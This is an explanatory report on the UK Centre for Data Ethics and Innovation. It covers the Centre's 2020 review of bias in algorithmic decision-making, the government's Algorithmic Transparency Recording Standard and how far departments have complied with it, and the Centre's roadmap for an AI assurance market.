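# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit

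## The founding of the Centre and its review of algorithmic bias, 2017 to 2021

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a British government body that advised ministers, regulators and public services on the ethical use of data and artificial intelligence, but had no power to compel them to follow its advice. The government announced it in the autumn 2017 Budget and set it up in 2018 inside DCMS, the culture and media department, which then also covered digital policy. In 2023 it moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) in February 2024, and the government dispersed its teams in January 2025. Much of its work in those later years built on its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, which it published in November 2020.

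### An adviser among three new bodies

DCMS consulted on its plans for twelve weeks from June 2018 and received more than 100 responses. The UK government's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), gave the CDEI three functions: to analyse and anticipate gaps in the rules on data and AI, to agree and set out best practice, and to advise ministers on where they needed to act. Respondents generally agreed that the Centre should not become a regulator, but disagreed about how it should combine ethics and innovation. Some businesses thought the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice. The government answered that the two aims support each other, but conceded that conflicts of interest could arise, particularly over data sharing.

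Respondents also complained, with some justification, that the field was crowded, as the government was creating two other AI bodies at the same time. The Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the business department, promoted the uptake of AI and oversaw the AI Sector Deal, a package of industrial policy. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, provided high-level leadership on that deal, with the Office for AI as its secretariat. This left the CDEI to focus on governance, including which rules, standards and guidance the technology needed.

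The Centre was formally an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its first chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with them. Ministers promised to give the Centre a legal basis in an Act of Parliament later, and to respond to its substantive recommendations within six months.

Looking back on its first two years, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) reported that its staff had grown from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5m in 2019/20 to £4.5m in 2021/22. By 2021 it had published twelve reports, on subjects from public sector data sharing to the use of AI in the pandemic. The two largest were reviews that ministers had commissioned in the autumn 2018 Budget.

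The first of these, in February 2020, dealt with online targeting, the systems that choose which adverts and posts a person sees. The CDEI found that nobody could properly hold the big platforms to account for these systems' effects on society. It recommended a regulator to supervise the platforms' systems and processes rather than categories of content, with powers to demand information and audit algorithms. According to the CDEI, the draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 adopted "the spirit" of this recommendation. The CDEI had also wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have the power to give researchers secure access to platform data, but the draft Bill only required Ofcom to investigate how access might improve.

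### The commission and the evidence

MPs had raised algorithmic bias before the Centre opened, in the Commons Science and Technology Committee's May 2018 report on algorithmic decision-making. When the government replied that September, The Register (2018) observed that the delay had let it point to plans already under way, including the CDEI, instead of answering the harder recommendations. UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list* reported that ministers were happy for the new Centre to examine bias but would only encourage public bodies to be open about their algorithms. Two years later, the Centre advised the government to make this openness compulsory.

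The Chancellor announced the bias review in October 2018. A summary of existing research, led by Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, followed in July 2019. An interim report then set three questions for the rest of the work: whether organisations have the data they need to detect bias, which statistical techniques can reduce it, and who should govern and audit algorithmic systems. The pandemic delayed the final report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), until 27 November 2020.

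The CDEI gathered evidence through an open call for submissions, interviews with banks and recruitment firms, and public polling. It also commissioned the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank, to study policing, and the AI company Faculty to compare technical methods for reducing bias. None of this work tested a live system for bias, so the findings describe organisations' practices and concerns but give little idea of how many people biased algorithms had harmed.

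### What the CDEI found in four sectors

The CDEI used "bias" to mean a systematic skew in decisions that leads to unfair outcomes. It considered only decisions that matter in a person's life, and looked at four areas where they are common.

Growth was fastest in recruitment, where firms were selling algorithmic tools for every stage of hiring, from placing adverts to ranking CVs and scoring video interviews. The danger is that a model trained on a company's past hires also learns its past preferences. One company's model treated the name "Jared" as a key sign of a good applicant. Amazon tested a system that consistently marked down women's CVs, but never deployed it. The CDEI still saw promise in these tools, partly because hiring by humans was already unequal. In British research, candidates from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications than white candidates to get a positive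 response. Employers also routinely collected demographic data, so they could check their results, but they had no British standard to check them against. Many vendors borrowed the American "four-fifths rule", which has no standing in UK law. It treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's.

Banks were more experienced and more cautious. In a 2019 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two-thirds of the firms that replied used machine learning somewhere. For credit scoring, however, most banks still used logistic regression, an older statistical method whose results they could explain to customers. Many banks avoided collecting the demographic data that would have shown whether their decisions disadvantaged one group. In an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company,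 participants moved twice as much money away from banks with loan algorithms when they learned that the algorithms used social media data or stand-ins for sex or ethnicity. Some participants, however, thought using a stand-in was fair if it made the decision more accurate.

The CDEI found very few algorithmic tools in operation in policing, although 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to forecast where crime would occur. Durham's force had a model that sorted people by their likelihood of offending within two years. The CDEI knew of no evidence that a British police algorithm was racially biased, but this offers little reassurance because it also wanted more research into how biased police data are. Home Office figures showed that officers stopped and searched Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people, and a model trained on such records may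 predict where the police will go rather than where crime will happen. There was no official national guidance, and one senior officer told RUSI that the result was "a patchwork quilt, uncoordinated".

Local government's use of algorithms was the hardest to examine. *The Guardian* had found that at least 140 of 408 councils had contracts for software that flags benefit fraud, identifies children at risk or allocates school places. When researchers at Cardiff University sent councils freedom of information requests, councils answered a fifth of them late or not at all. Councils had lost £16 billion of funding over a decade and hoped that prediction would save money. The CDEI doubted that it would, at least in the short term. Many councils had poor data, and when a model identifies a family at risk, the council has an obligation to help. Some councils had held off buying such tools because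 they could not afford to follow up the results.

### Why deleting the sensitive data does not work

The CDEI judged that leaving protected characteristics out of an algorithm's data is rarely an effective remedy for bias. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". The Equality Act 2010 names nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex.

Data that leave out race and sex can still carry information about them, because postcodes correlate with race and job titles with sex. Car insurance is a good natural experiment. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers could not charge men and women different rates, so British insurers turned to occupation, car model, engine size and devices that track driving. Men still paid significantly more than women. At the time of the review, no court had decided whether this was legitimate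 pricing of risk or discrimination by proxy.

Deleting the data also prevents organisations from checking for bias, since an employer that does not know which applicants are women cannot find out whether its software rejects them more often. Data protection law expressly allows organisations to hold such information for monitoring equality, though not for making decisions about individuals, but several told the CDEI that the law forbade them to hold it. In polling reported in *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), support for using ethnicity data to monitor and tackle bias in recruitment exceeded opposition by 59 percentage points.

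In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because its admissions program marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The school had built the program to copy its human selectors, and its decisions matched theirs 90 to 95% of the time. The CDEI remarked that the selectors' own bias would probably never have come to light without the program.

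### Measures of fairness that conflict

Once an organisation has the data, it has to decide what a fair result would look like. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions. Three matter most here:

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets the good outcome.
- Equalised odds: people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group, and people who do not deserve it have the same chance of getting it by mistake.
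- Calibration: a given score or verdict is equally reliable in every group.

Each sounds reasonable, but in general a model cannot satisfy them all. In an invented example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. 80 applicants in group A and 60 in group B would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Applicants the lender approves | 80 | 40 |
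| Approved applicants who repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Good payers the lender refuses | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The lender's model is calibrated. In both groups, nine in ten approved applicants repay, and four in ten refused applicants would have repaid. But among applicants who would repay, those in group B are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

Suppose the lender corrects this by matching group A's error rates in group B. In group A it refused 10% of the good payers and approved 8 of the 20 bad payers, or 40%. In group B it therefore approves 54 of the 60 good payers and 16 of the 40 bad payers. Equalised odds now hold, but calibration no longer does, because only 54 of the 70 people approved in group B repay, which is 77% against group A's 90%. Demographic parity also fails, because the lender approves 80 people in group A and 70 in group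 B. As long as the groups repay at different rates, only a model that makes no errors could achieve both calibration and equalised odds.

The CDEI's real example was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica pointed out that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither measure accounts for whether the police were more likely to arrest one group.

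A developer must therefore fix a definition of "fair" before building the model, whereas a human official can leave the word vague and weigh each case. The CDEI thought that data scientists should not choose the definition alone, because the choice is a policy decision expressed in mathematics. It could offer no rule for choosing, and said that no clear framework for making the choice existed.

### How equality law limits corrections

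British law narrows the choice further. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and an organisation has almost no defence for it, even if the motive is to help a disadvantaged group. Indirect discrimination means applying a general rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

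If group A in the lending example above is men and group B is women, the looser cut-off for group B means that the lender refuses some men whom it would have approved as women. The CDEI warned that adjusting decision thresholds or reweighting a model by protected characteristic carries legal risk. Resampling the training data to make them representative is probably safe, because any unequal effect would be indirect and easier to justify. Many late-stage corrections also require using sensitive data in decisions about individuals, which data protection law restricts. Much of the available software came from the United States, where the law allows more affirmative action.

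The CDEI knew of only one case that had tested AI in decision-making under the Equality Act. In that case, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, although there was no evidence that it was. Public bodies had a duty to look for bias but no clear guidance on which remedies were lawful if they found it.

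### The recommendations

The CDEI made seventeen recommendations. Several addressed gaps in particular sectors. For example, it asked the Home Office to settle who was responsible for data analytics in policing, and the government to write national guidance for councils. It wanted official guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including which corrections for bias are lawful, and new regulations or amendments to the Act if guidance proved insufficient. It also wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, to have the capacity to investigate algorithms. Its later work on AI assurance grew out of its call for a market in auditing and certification.

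In its review of algorithmic bias, the Centre rejected both a new regulator for algorithms and a separate body of law. Most algorithms are one part of a decision that a regulator already oversees, and a special regime would hold a bank's software to one standard of fairness and its loan officers to another.

The boldest proposal was the sixteenth, a mandatory transparency obligation. It would bind every public body that uses an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Both conditions had to hold. A chatbot that suggests a web page has influence over something trivial, and software that prints a standard letter after a decision has no influence on it, so neither would count. A model that sorts people into high, medium and low risk would. The body would have to publish, without waiting for a request:

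- how the whole decision process works and what part the algorithm plays in it, including human oversight;
- what type of model it is, what data it learned from and their known limitations;
- what steps the body took to monitor fairness;
- why it designed the process this way, with its impact assessments.

The CDEI envisaged a general exemption for national security. It thought public bodies could protect commercial secrets and reduce the risk of people gaming the system by publishing only high-level details. It acknowledged that much of this information was in principle already available under freedom of information law, but argued that routine publication in a consistent form would be more effective than answering requests one by one. It left open whether there should be one central register or several, and suggested a pilot.

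### The exam grades and an adviser's objection

Algorithms became front-page news after the main work on the review was done but before it was published. Because of the pandemic, the governments of all four UK nations had cancelled that summer's school exams and replaced them with teachers' assessments. A statistical process then adjusted these to keep results close to those of earlier years. After a public outcry in August 2020, the governments withdrew the adjusted grades. In a short case study, the CDEI listed the kinds of fairness at stake, including fairness between year groups, between schools and to the individual pupil, but did not judge how the exam authorities had balanced them.

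The CDEI was badly placed to comment on the 2020 exam algorithm because its chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, the English exams regulator. A footnote to the review disclosed this and said he had recused himself from any changes to the final version. Most of the work predated the exam results, so the conflict probably had little effect on the findings, but it kept the government's adviser on algorithmic fairness out of the year's largest argument about the subject. The controversy affected public opinion less than the headlines suggested. Among people who knew that organisations used algorithms in decisions about them, the share who objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% before August to 23% in October.

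The sharpest criticism came from one of the review's three independent advisers, the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, who published an objection on the same day in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020). The adviser supported the findings but thought the review did not go far enough because its terms of reference were built on the word "bias". A longer version, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), argues that "bias" suggests individual prejudice, while the underlying problem is that systems which learn from unequal data compound the inequality. It also argues that guidance and self-regulation had already failed, and that the CDEI should have asked for new legislation covering private companies as well as public bodies.

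The review partly answers this criticism. The CDEI counted past social inequality, not only prejudice, among the causes of bias, and wrote that it could not separate algorithmic bias from biased decision-making more broadly. It also left open the possibility of legislation if guidance failed. But the adviser has the stronger argument on the scope of the law, as an example in the review shows. The CDEI described a job-seeker whom many employers reject because they all bought the same screening software, which rejects people for some irrelevant trait that is not a protected characteristic. This "feels very much like systematic discrimination", it wrote, and the Equality Act "provides no obvious protection". Clearer guidance on the Act would not help that person. The CDEI suggested that data protection law might, though no court had tested the point.

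### The government's response

The six-month deadline for a reply passed in late May 2021. In mid-June the minister Kemi Badenoch said in a written answer that the government was still considering two proposals very similar to the Centre's, from a separate commission on race, for guidance on the Equality Act and transparency for public bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Racial Discrimination*, 2021).

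The formal response came about five weeks late, at the start of July, as Taylor's term was ending. In the UK government's *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor* (2021), the minister credited both commissioned reviews with helping to shape policy. The government also published *Appendix A update on algorithmic bias*, which deals with the bias review and appears to have accompanied the letter.

The government acted first on the transparency proposal. In November 2021, the Cabinet Office published a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, which has since become the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) (Hansard, *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*, 2021). The government was less receptive to the proposal for guidance on the Equality Act. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics equality* reproduces a written question about what the government had done to develop this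 guidance. The answer began by restating that the Act already covers discrimination through an algorithm, and that the key test is whether the employer or service provider acts lawfully. The CDEI had asked for guidance because organisations could not tell how that test applied to them.

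## The public register of government algorithms, 2021 to 2026

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, for publication in a repository on GOV.UK. The CDEI had asked for a compulsory scheme, but the first version, in November 2021, was voluntary, and by March 2024 it had produced seven records. The government then made it mandatory for central departments through policy rather than an Act of Parliament. By 23 November 2026 the repository held 157 records. There is no central count of the government's algorithms, so the share these records cover is unknown.

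### Designing the template

The CDEI developed the algorithmic transparency standard with the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the government's digital and data work. Ministers had already committed to algorithmic transparency in their national strategies on data and AI, and civil society groups were pressing for it, according to the CDEI's 2022 blog post *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard*. The government made a similar promise in its 2021–2023 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, according to the partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*.

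The CDEI also commissioned the research company BritainThinks to ask members of the public what they would want to know. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* reported that participants wanted every category of information about an algorithm to be available somewhere, most likely on one central website. They expected journalists and researchers, rather than themselves, to study it and raise any concerns. BritainThinks thought that publication might increase public understanding and trust, but only slightly, because few people took much interest in the subject. Ministers, however, have since defended the policy mainly as a way to build trust.

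Pilots began in January 2022. Officials from the CDEI and the CDDO took each team through the template in a workshop, helped it write a first draft for one of its tools, and held a second workshop to discuss how the exercise had gone. A version for use across government followed in 2023.

### Which tools need a record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (December 2024) sets out the present rules. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect or interacts directly with the public. A chatbot that suggests web pages to the public therefore needs a record, although the CDEI would have left it out.

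The "significant influence" test is fairly easy to meet, because a tool only has to meaningfully assist a decision, for example by scoring or sorting cases for an official to decide. A decision has "public effect" if it affects members of the public, such as by changing their finances, rights or eligibility for a programme. Models that only inform general policy are normally exempt because they do not influence decisions about particular people or organisations.

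The same technology can therefore need a record in one setting and not in another. The policy includes these examples:

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms | Digitising handwritten documents for an archive |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant's identity | Unlocking an official's work phone |
| Chatbot | Answering the public on a website | Answering staff who need IT support |
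| Language model | Summarising the public's replies to a consultation | Summarising an internal meeting |
| Statistical model | Adding patients to the Covid shielding list | Estimating overall demand for a service |

Text recognition might look like clerical work, but software that misreads some people's handwriting could make their applications less likely to succeed.

The obligation begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage, and departments must update the record when they retire the tool. It applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to their agencies and other arm's-length bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. It does not cover police forces or councils, although the CDEI had found algorithms hardest to examine in local government. The government recommends that the wider public sector also use the standard.

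Each department appoints a single point of contact, an official who lists the tools in scope and makes sure that the teams responsible write the records. The published rules do not provide for an outside body to check this list. A department publishes nothing about a tool that it overlooks or whose influence it decides is not significant.

### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and explains in a few sentences what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. It covers who is accountable for the tool, which companies supplied it, how it works, what data it uses, and what the organisation has done about the risks.

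The UK government's official guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates Tier 1 with an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. According to the entry, staff used to apply each school's admissions criteria by hand, parents' appeals sometimes uncovered mistakes, and the algorithm now applies the same criteria automatically. A parent could understand the entry without technical knowledge.

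Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Collecting it can take much longer because operational staff, data scientists and suppliers may each hold part of it. Lawyers, press officers and senior managers may all have to approve the text. This work gives officials some reason to put off writing a record, as does the guidance's warning that it may attract media attention, particularly if the organisation has never disclosed the tool before.

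One entry in the register describes Find Exporters, a Department for Business and Trade tool that predicts which companies export goods, so that officials can decide which ones to approach with offers of help. The UK government's *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* announced the record in December 2024, along with thirteen others. Officials previously searched data on more than five million registered companies by more manual methods. A company's owner can learn from the record that an algorithm helps decide which companies the department contacts, and that a member of staff makes the final choice. According to the announcement, the records also cover the training data, the underlying technology and how risks are managed.

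The owner cannot learn from the record how the tool rated their company. Each tool has one record, which describes the tool as a whole, and the standard deliberately leaves out information about individuals. This matters little for Find Exporters, since the worst outcome is that a company misses an offer of help. It matters more for another tool in the same batch, which the Home Office uses to route visit applications by complexity. Applicants can find out that the tool exists, but to learn how it handled their application, they have to use other means, such as a request under data protection law.

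### What departments may withhold

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials write a full internal version of the record and consider how they would respond if somebody requested it under the Act. If they would release everything, they publish the full record. If they would black out some passages, they remove those passages or make them vaguer. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record. The government expects this last case to be rare.

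Using the rules of an existing Act saved work because every department already has staff who apply them. It also means that the ATRS rarely makes departments disclose anything that a specific request could not have obtained. It mainly helps people find out about tools they don't already know enough about to request.

The government recommends that a department give a reason when it withholds a whole field. The policy's two model answers are a paragraph weighing the public interest for and against disclosure, and the words "EXEMPT: National security" alone.

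The UK government was firmer about commercial secrets, warning departments that applying this exemption too broadly would undermine the policy. It said companies that sell algorithms for use on the public should be comfortable with the transparency expected of public bodies, and it wants departments to make this clear when they invite bids. In its guidance, the government is also sceptical of security as a reason not to publish, because if the general description in a record is enough to endanger a system, the system probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

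The repository has no record of a completely exempt tool, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that a department has forgotten or has not yet recorded.

### From voluntary to mandatory

Sources give different years for the change because it happened in stages. On 6 February 2024, the government announced in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that it would "now be making use of the ATRS a requirement for all government departments", as UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reported. It also planned to extend the requirement to the broader public sector over time, but gave no date.

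The roll-out started in March 2024. The first phase covered sixteen ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. The second covered the remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies. The government did not publish the policy defining which bodies and tools were in scope until 17 December 2024, so for most of the first year the public could not see exactly what the obligation on departments covered.

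In January 2025 the team responsible moved into an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), the central digital team within DSIT. That May the team released version 4 of the template, which has clearer questions and separates the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in operation. The new version also suits ready-made products and language models that departments buy, according to GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

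The government's policy dates the mandate to 6 February 2024, but *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, dates it to 2025, probably because much of the work with arm's-length bodies took place that year. The article also describes Estonia's pilot of a translated version of the standard, and a review by international experts whose recommendations the British government was considering for a future update.

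None of these steps created a legal duty. On 24 February 2026, the minister Ian Murray described the ATRS as "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government enforces the mandate mainly through spending controls. When a team requests money for a tool in scope, it must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

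This gives the government some leverage over new projects, but less over tools that departments have already paid for. Teams also only have to commit to publishing a record, and Murray mentioned no penalty for breaking that commitment. A future government could drop the requirement without asking Parliament.

### How far departments have complied

The first counts came from the press and campaigners. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* gives the figures below for March 2024 and January 2025. Computer Weekly also published the February 2025 figure, which dates from the same time as *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), an article by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The May 2025 figure comes from GDS, and the April 2026 figure comes from the article on the OECD's site.

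| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| February 2025 | 47 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| 23 November 2026 | 157 |

The March 2024 figure was very low even for a voluntary scheme. That month the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that public bodies answering its survey had deployed AI for 74 purposes. Some of these were probably internal uses that needed no record. But the survey did not cover every body, and the ATRS applies to complex statistical tools as well as AI. Only eight of 32 organisations told the auditors that they always or usually complied with the standard.

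Announcing a mandate made little difference at first. The register held 33 records in late January 2025, but departments and other bodies had published fourteen of them on 17 December, and councils outside the mandate had volunteered another ten on 28 January. Unless records had since been withdrawn, the register therefore held at most nine before mid-December, two more than in March.

Two days after the councils published theirs, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned DSIT's most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby, about the total. "We need to get more out," Munby said, adding that the standard had not been mandatory for long and that about twenty more records were due in February. The committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published that March, concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. The committee asked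 DSIT to report within six months on how well each department was complying. It was also "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector to bring about change.

GDS staff gave a more practical explanation for the delay. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who oversaw departments' adoption of the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams submit their records immediately. Departments had to search through large amounts of information to find their tools, and many needed help. In July 2025 GDS began offering public bodies tailored sessions on mapping tools and writing records.

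Departments also had until the end of 2025 to publish records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reports on its roadmap that they did so. This is progress, and the total had more than doubled by the following spring. But the target did not cover arm's-length bodies, tools introduced after March 2025 or tools that departments had failed to identify. Meeting it therefore cannot establish GDS's claim, on the same roadmap, that the result is "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used in central government services".

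Publication has since slowed, from about six records a month between May 2025 and April 2026 to about four a month up to November. This could mean that departments have nearly finished publishing their records, or that they are putting less effort into it. Without a list of all the tools in use, there is no way to tell which from the number of records.

In a ministerial answer to Parliament on 28 November 2025, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), Murray said that departments had published "over 36" records. GDS had counted 59 in May and more than 70 later. The blog post that gave the May figure also mentioned 26 recent records from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations. These add up to 36, so somebody may have mistaken a recent batch for the total.

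### Whether the records build trust

The strongest official argument for the ATRS is that openness makes people more willing to trust the state's use of algorithms. GDS lists an evaluation of this claim on its roadmap as complete in March 2026. GDS describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records to determine how well they increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It gives no sample, measure or result on the roadmap, and says only that the work provided "insights" for future reporting.

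Analysing the records can show whether they are complete and clearly written, but to find out whether they change anyone's mind, researchers would have to show them to people, preferably with a comparison group that had not seen them. The roadmap does not mention whether GDS did this. The best available evidence on this point is still the research by BritainThinks, which predates the repository and led the firm to expect only a slight effect.

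Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data, welcomes the ATRS but thinks it is "not sufficient in earning trust in the government's use of AI". Freeguard wants politicians to explain what they mean by AI and which problems they expect a tool to solve, and to ask different communities where its limits should be. A group of academics including Jo Bates and Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield told the Public Accounts Committee that registration of AI systems should be mandatory, and that members of the public and other non-commercial groups should help decide what information the government releases.

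These critics are right that a repository cannot replace consultation. But Freeguard also makes the best case for the existing records, which is that civil society groups can use them to find out where the government uses algorithms and then tell the public. Participants in the BritainThinks research had expected experts to do this for them. This works only if the register is reasonably complete, so the missing records are a more serious problem than the published ones having few readers.

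### A register without a central count

Big Brother Watch complained in February 2025 that departments had spent years experimenting with algorithms "behind closed doors", and that the public was only beginning to learn how they used them. Ministers usually answer questions about this use by pointing to the ATRS. In reply to a parliamentary question in April 2025 about which language models the public sector was using, the minister Feryal Clark said that the published records showed a mixture of in-house and commercial products (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Murray again cited the ATRS on 13 February 2026, when asked whether DSIT kept or planned a register of AI systems across government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

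Eleven days later, in the answer about enforcement, Murray acknowledged that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", but added that work under the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan was making reporting more consistent. The two answers are compatible, because many internal tools need no ATRS record. Together, though, they mean that the government was offering the repository in place of a register without a full list to check it against.

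The position was much the same in November 2026, when a minister told Parliament in reply to written question 44419 that the government did not centrally track the use of AI models. The Cabinet Office was planning a repository, but it will not show how many ATRS records are missing unless it also covers older statistical tools, which can also need a record.

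## The plan for an AI assurance market, 2021 to 2026

Public bodies write their own entries in the register of algorithms, so readers can't tell from an entry whether a tool works as described. Companies that buy AI have a similar problem with their suppliers' claims. In December 2021 the CDEI proposed to solve it through AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It wanted Britain to have a "thriving and effective" system of independent checks within five years. The government valued the resulting industry at about £1bn in 2024, but has since conceded that the quality of the industry's services is unclear.

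### A model from financial audit

An employer that buys hiring software has to rely largely on the vendor's claims about how well it works, and applicants know even less. The CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) divides this into two problems: gathering reliable evidence about the system, and putting it in a form that buyers, regulators and the public can use. Without that evidence, people may trust flawed software or reject sound software.

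Investors have a similar problem with company accounts, and rely on auditors to solve it. In a longer version of the roadmap, the CDEI took five elements from accounting: three parties, an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. In hiring, the three parties are the vendor, who answers for the software, the auditor, who examines it, and the employer, who relies on the auditor's conclusion. The criteria were the weakest element because auditors of AI had no commonly accepted standards, so the CDEI thought their work was closer to giving advice.

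The CDEI sorted the people and organisations involved into four groups:

- the supply chain: developers, executives who buy systems, staff who use them and people affected by the results;
- the assurance providers who examine the systems;
- researchers, journalists and activists who look for problems from outside;
- the government, regulators, and standards, professional and accreditation bodies, which set expectations for everyone else.

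An earlier blog post, the CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with a fixed standard, as certification does, and requires an independent checker. Risk assurance is an open-ended examination of how a system works and what harm it might do. It takes more judgement, and a company can do it for itself. The CDEI complained that people expected impact assessments to prove compliance, and audits to settle questions that need judgement. It wanted developers to look for problems themselves and then let an outsider test the results.

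The roadmap's six priority areas were demand, the market, standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. Buyers had to ask for evidence, and a market of providers had to supply it. Standards would make the results comparable, while professional and accreditation bodies would "check the checkers". Regulators had to turn their concerns into testable requirements. Companies had to give researchers access to their systems, as many do in cyber security, where some pay outsiders who report flaws.

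### Checking a hiring tool

Suppose an employer is considering software that scores applicants' CVs. Each check answers a different question:

| Check | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom might the software harm, and how? | Whether the harm happens in practice |
| Performance test | Is it as accurate as the vendor claims? | Whether it is aiming at the right result |
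| Bias audit | Do its results differ between groups? | How much difference is acceptable |
| Compliance audit | Does the employer follow the law and its own policies? | Harms that those rules do not cover |
| Certification | Does the software meet an agreed standard? | Anything outside the standard |

Impact assessments and bias audits are forms of risk assurance, while compliance audits and certification are forms of compliance assurance. Performance tests can be either, depending on whether there is an agreed pass mark.

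DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) includes an invented bias audit of such a tool, which shows that the software may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer buys it anyway, but has staff review applications from anyone who declares a disability, and the vendor agrees to repeat the audit every six months. Applicants who keep a disability private or have no diagnosis get no such review, even though the employer knows the software may treat them unfairly.

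The auditor must also choose a measure of bias. The same software can pass on one measure, such as calibration, and fail on another, such as equalised odds, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The CDEI therefore wanted standards bodies to agree on a few measures, and regulators or industry bodies to advise on how much bias is acceptable in each setting.

Performance tests can mislead when they report only an average. In another of DSIT's examples, a vendor claims that its software is 97% accurate at transcribing native English speakers in job interviews. An employer tests it on both native and non-native speakers, finds 95% accuracy, and buys it because that exceeds its 90% benchmark for human transcription. DSIT gives no separate result for each group. If native speakers supplied four-fifths of the words and the software was 97% accurate for them, it would be only 87%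 accurate for non-native speakers, below the human benchmark.

A high score also means little if the software was designed to do the wrong thing. The CDEI's bias review describes a medical school admissions program that would have scored well on a test of how accurately it copied the human selectors, but it reproduced their bias.

### What the CDEI and the RTA built

After publishing the roadmap, the CDEI spent a year asking industry about the barriers to AI assurance. The CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) describes ministerial roundtables, interviews, an event with the trade body techUK and an online survey. The work focused on recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles because their main risks differ.

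Respondents in all three sectors gave high priority to the lack of knowledge and skills, according to the CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022). Those in recruitment and vehicles ranked lack of demand equally high. Recruiters often assumed that the vendor had already made the necessary checks, and many did not know that they might have to monitor the software themselves. Respondents in finance gave high priority to regulatory uncertainty. Companies across the sectors hesitated to pay for checks that future rules might make irrelevant. The recruitment findings are less certain because fewer people from that sector responded.

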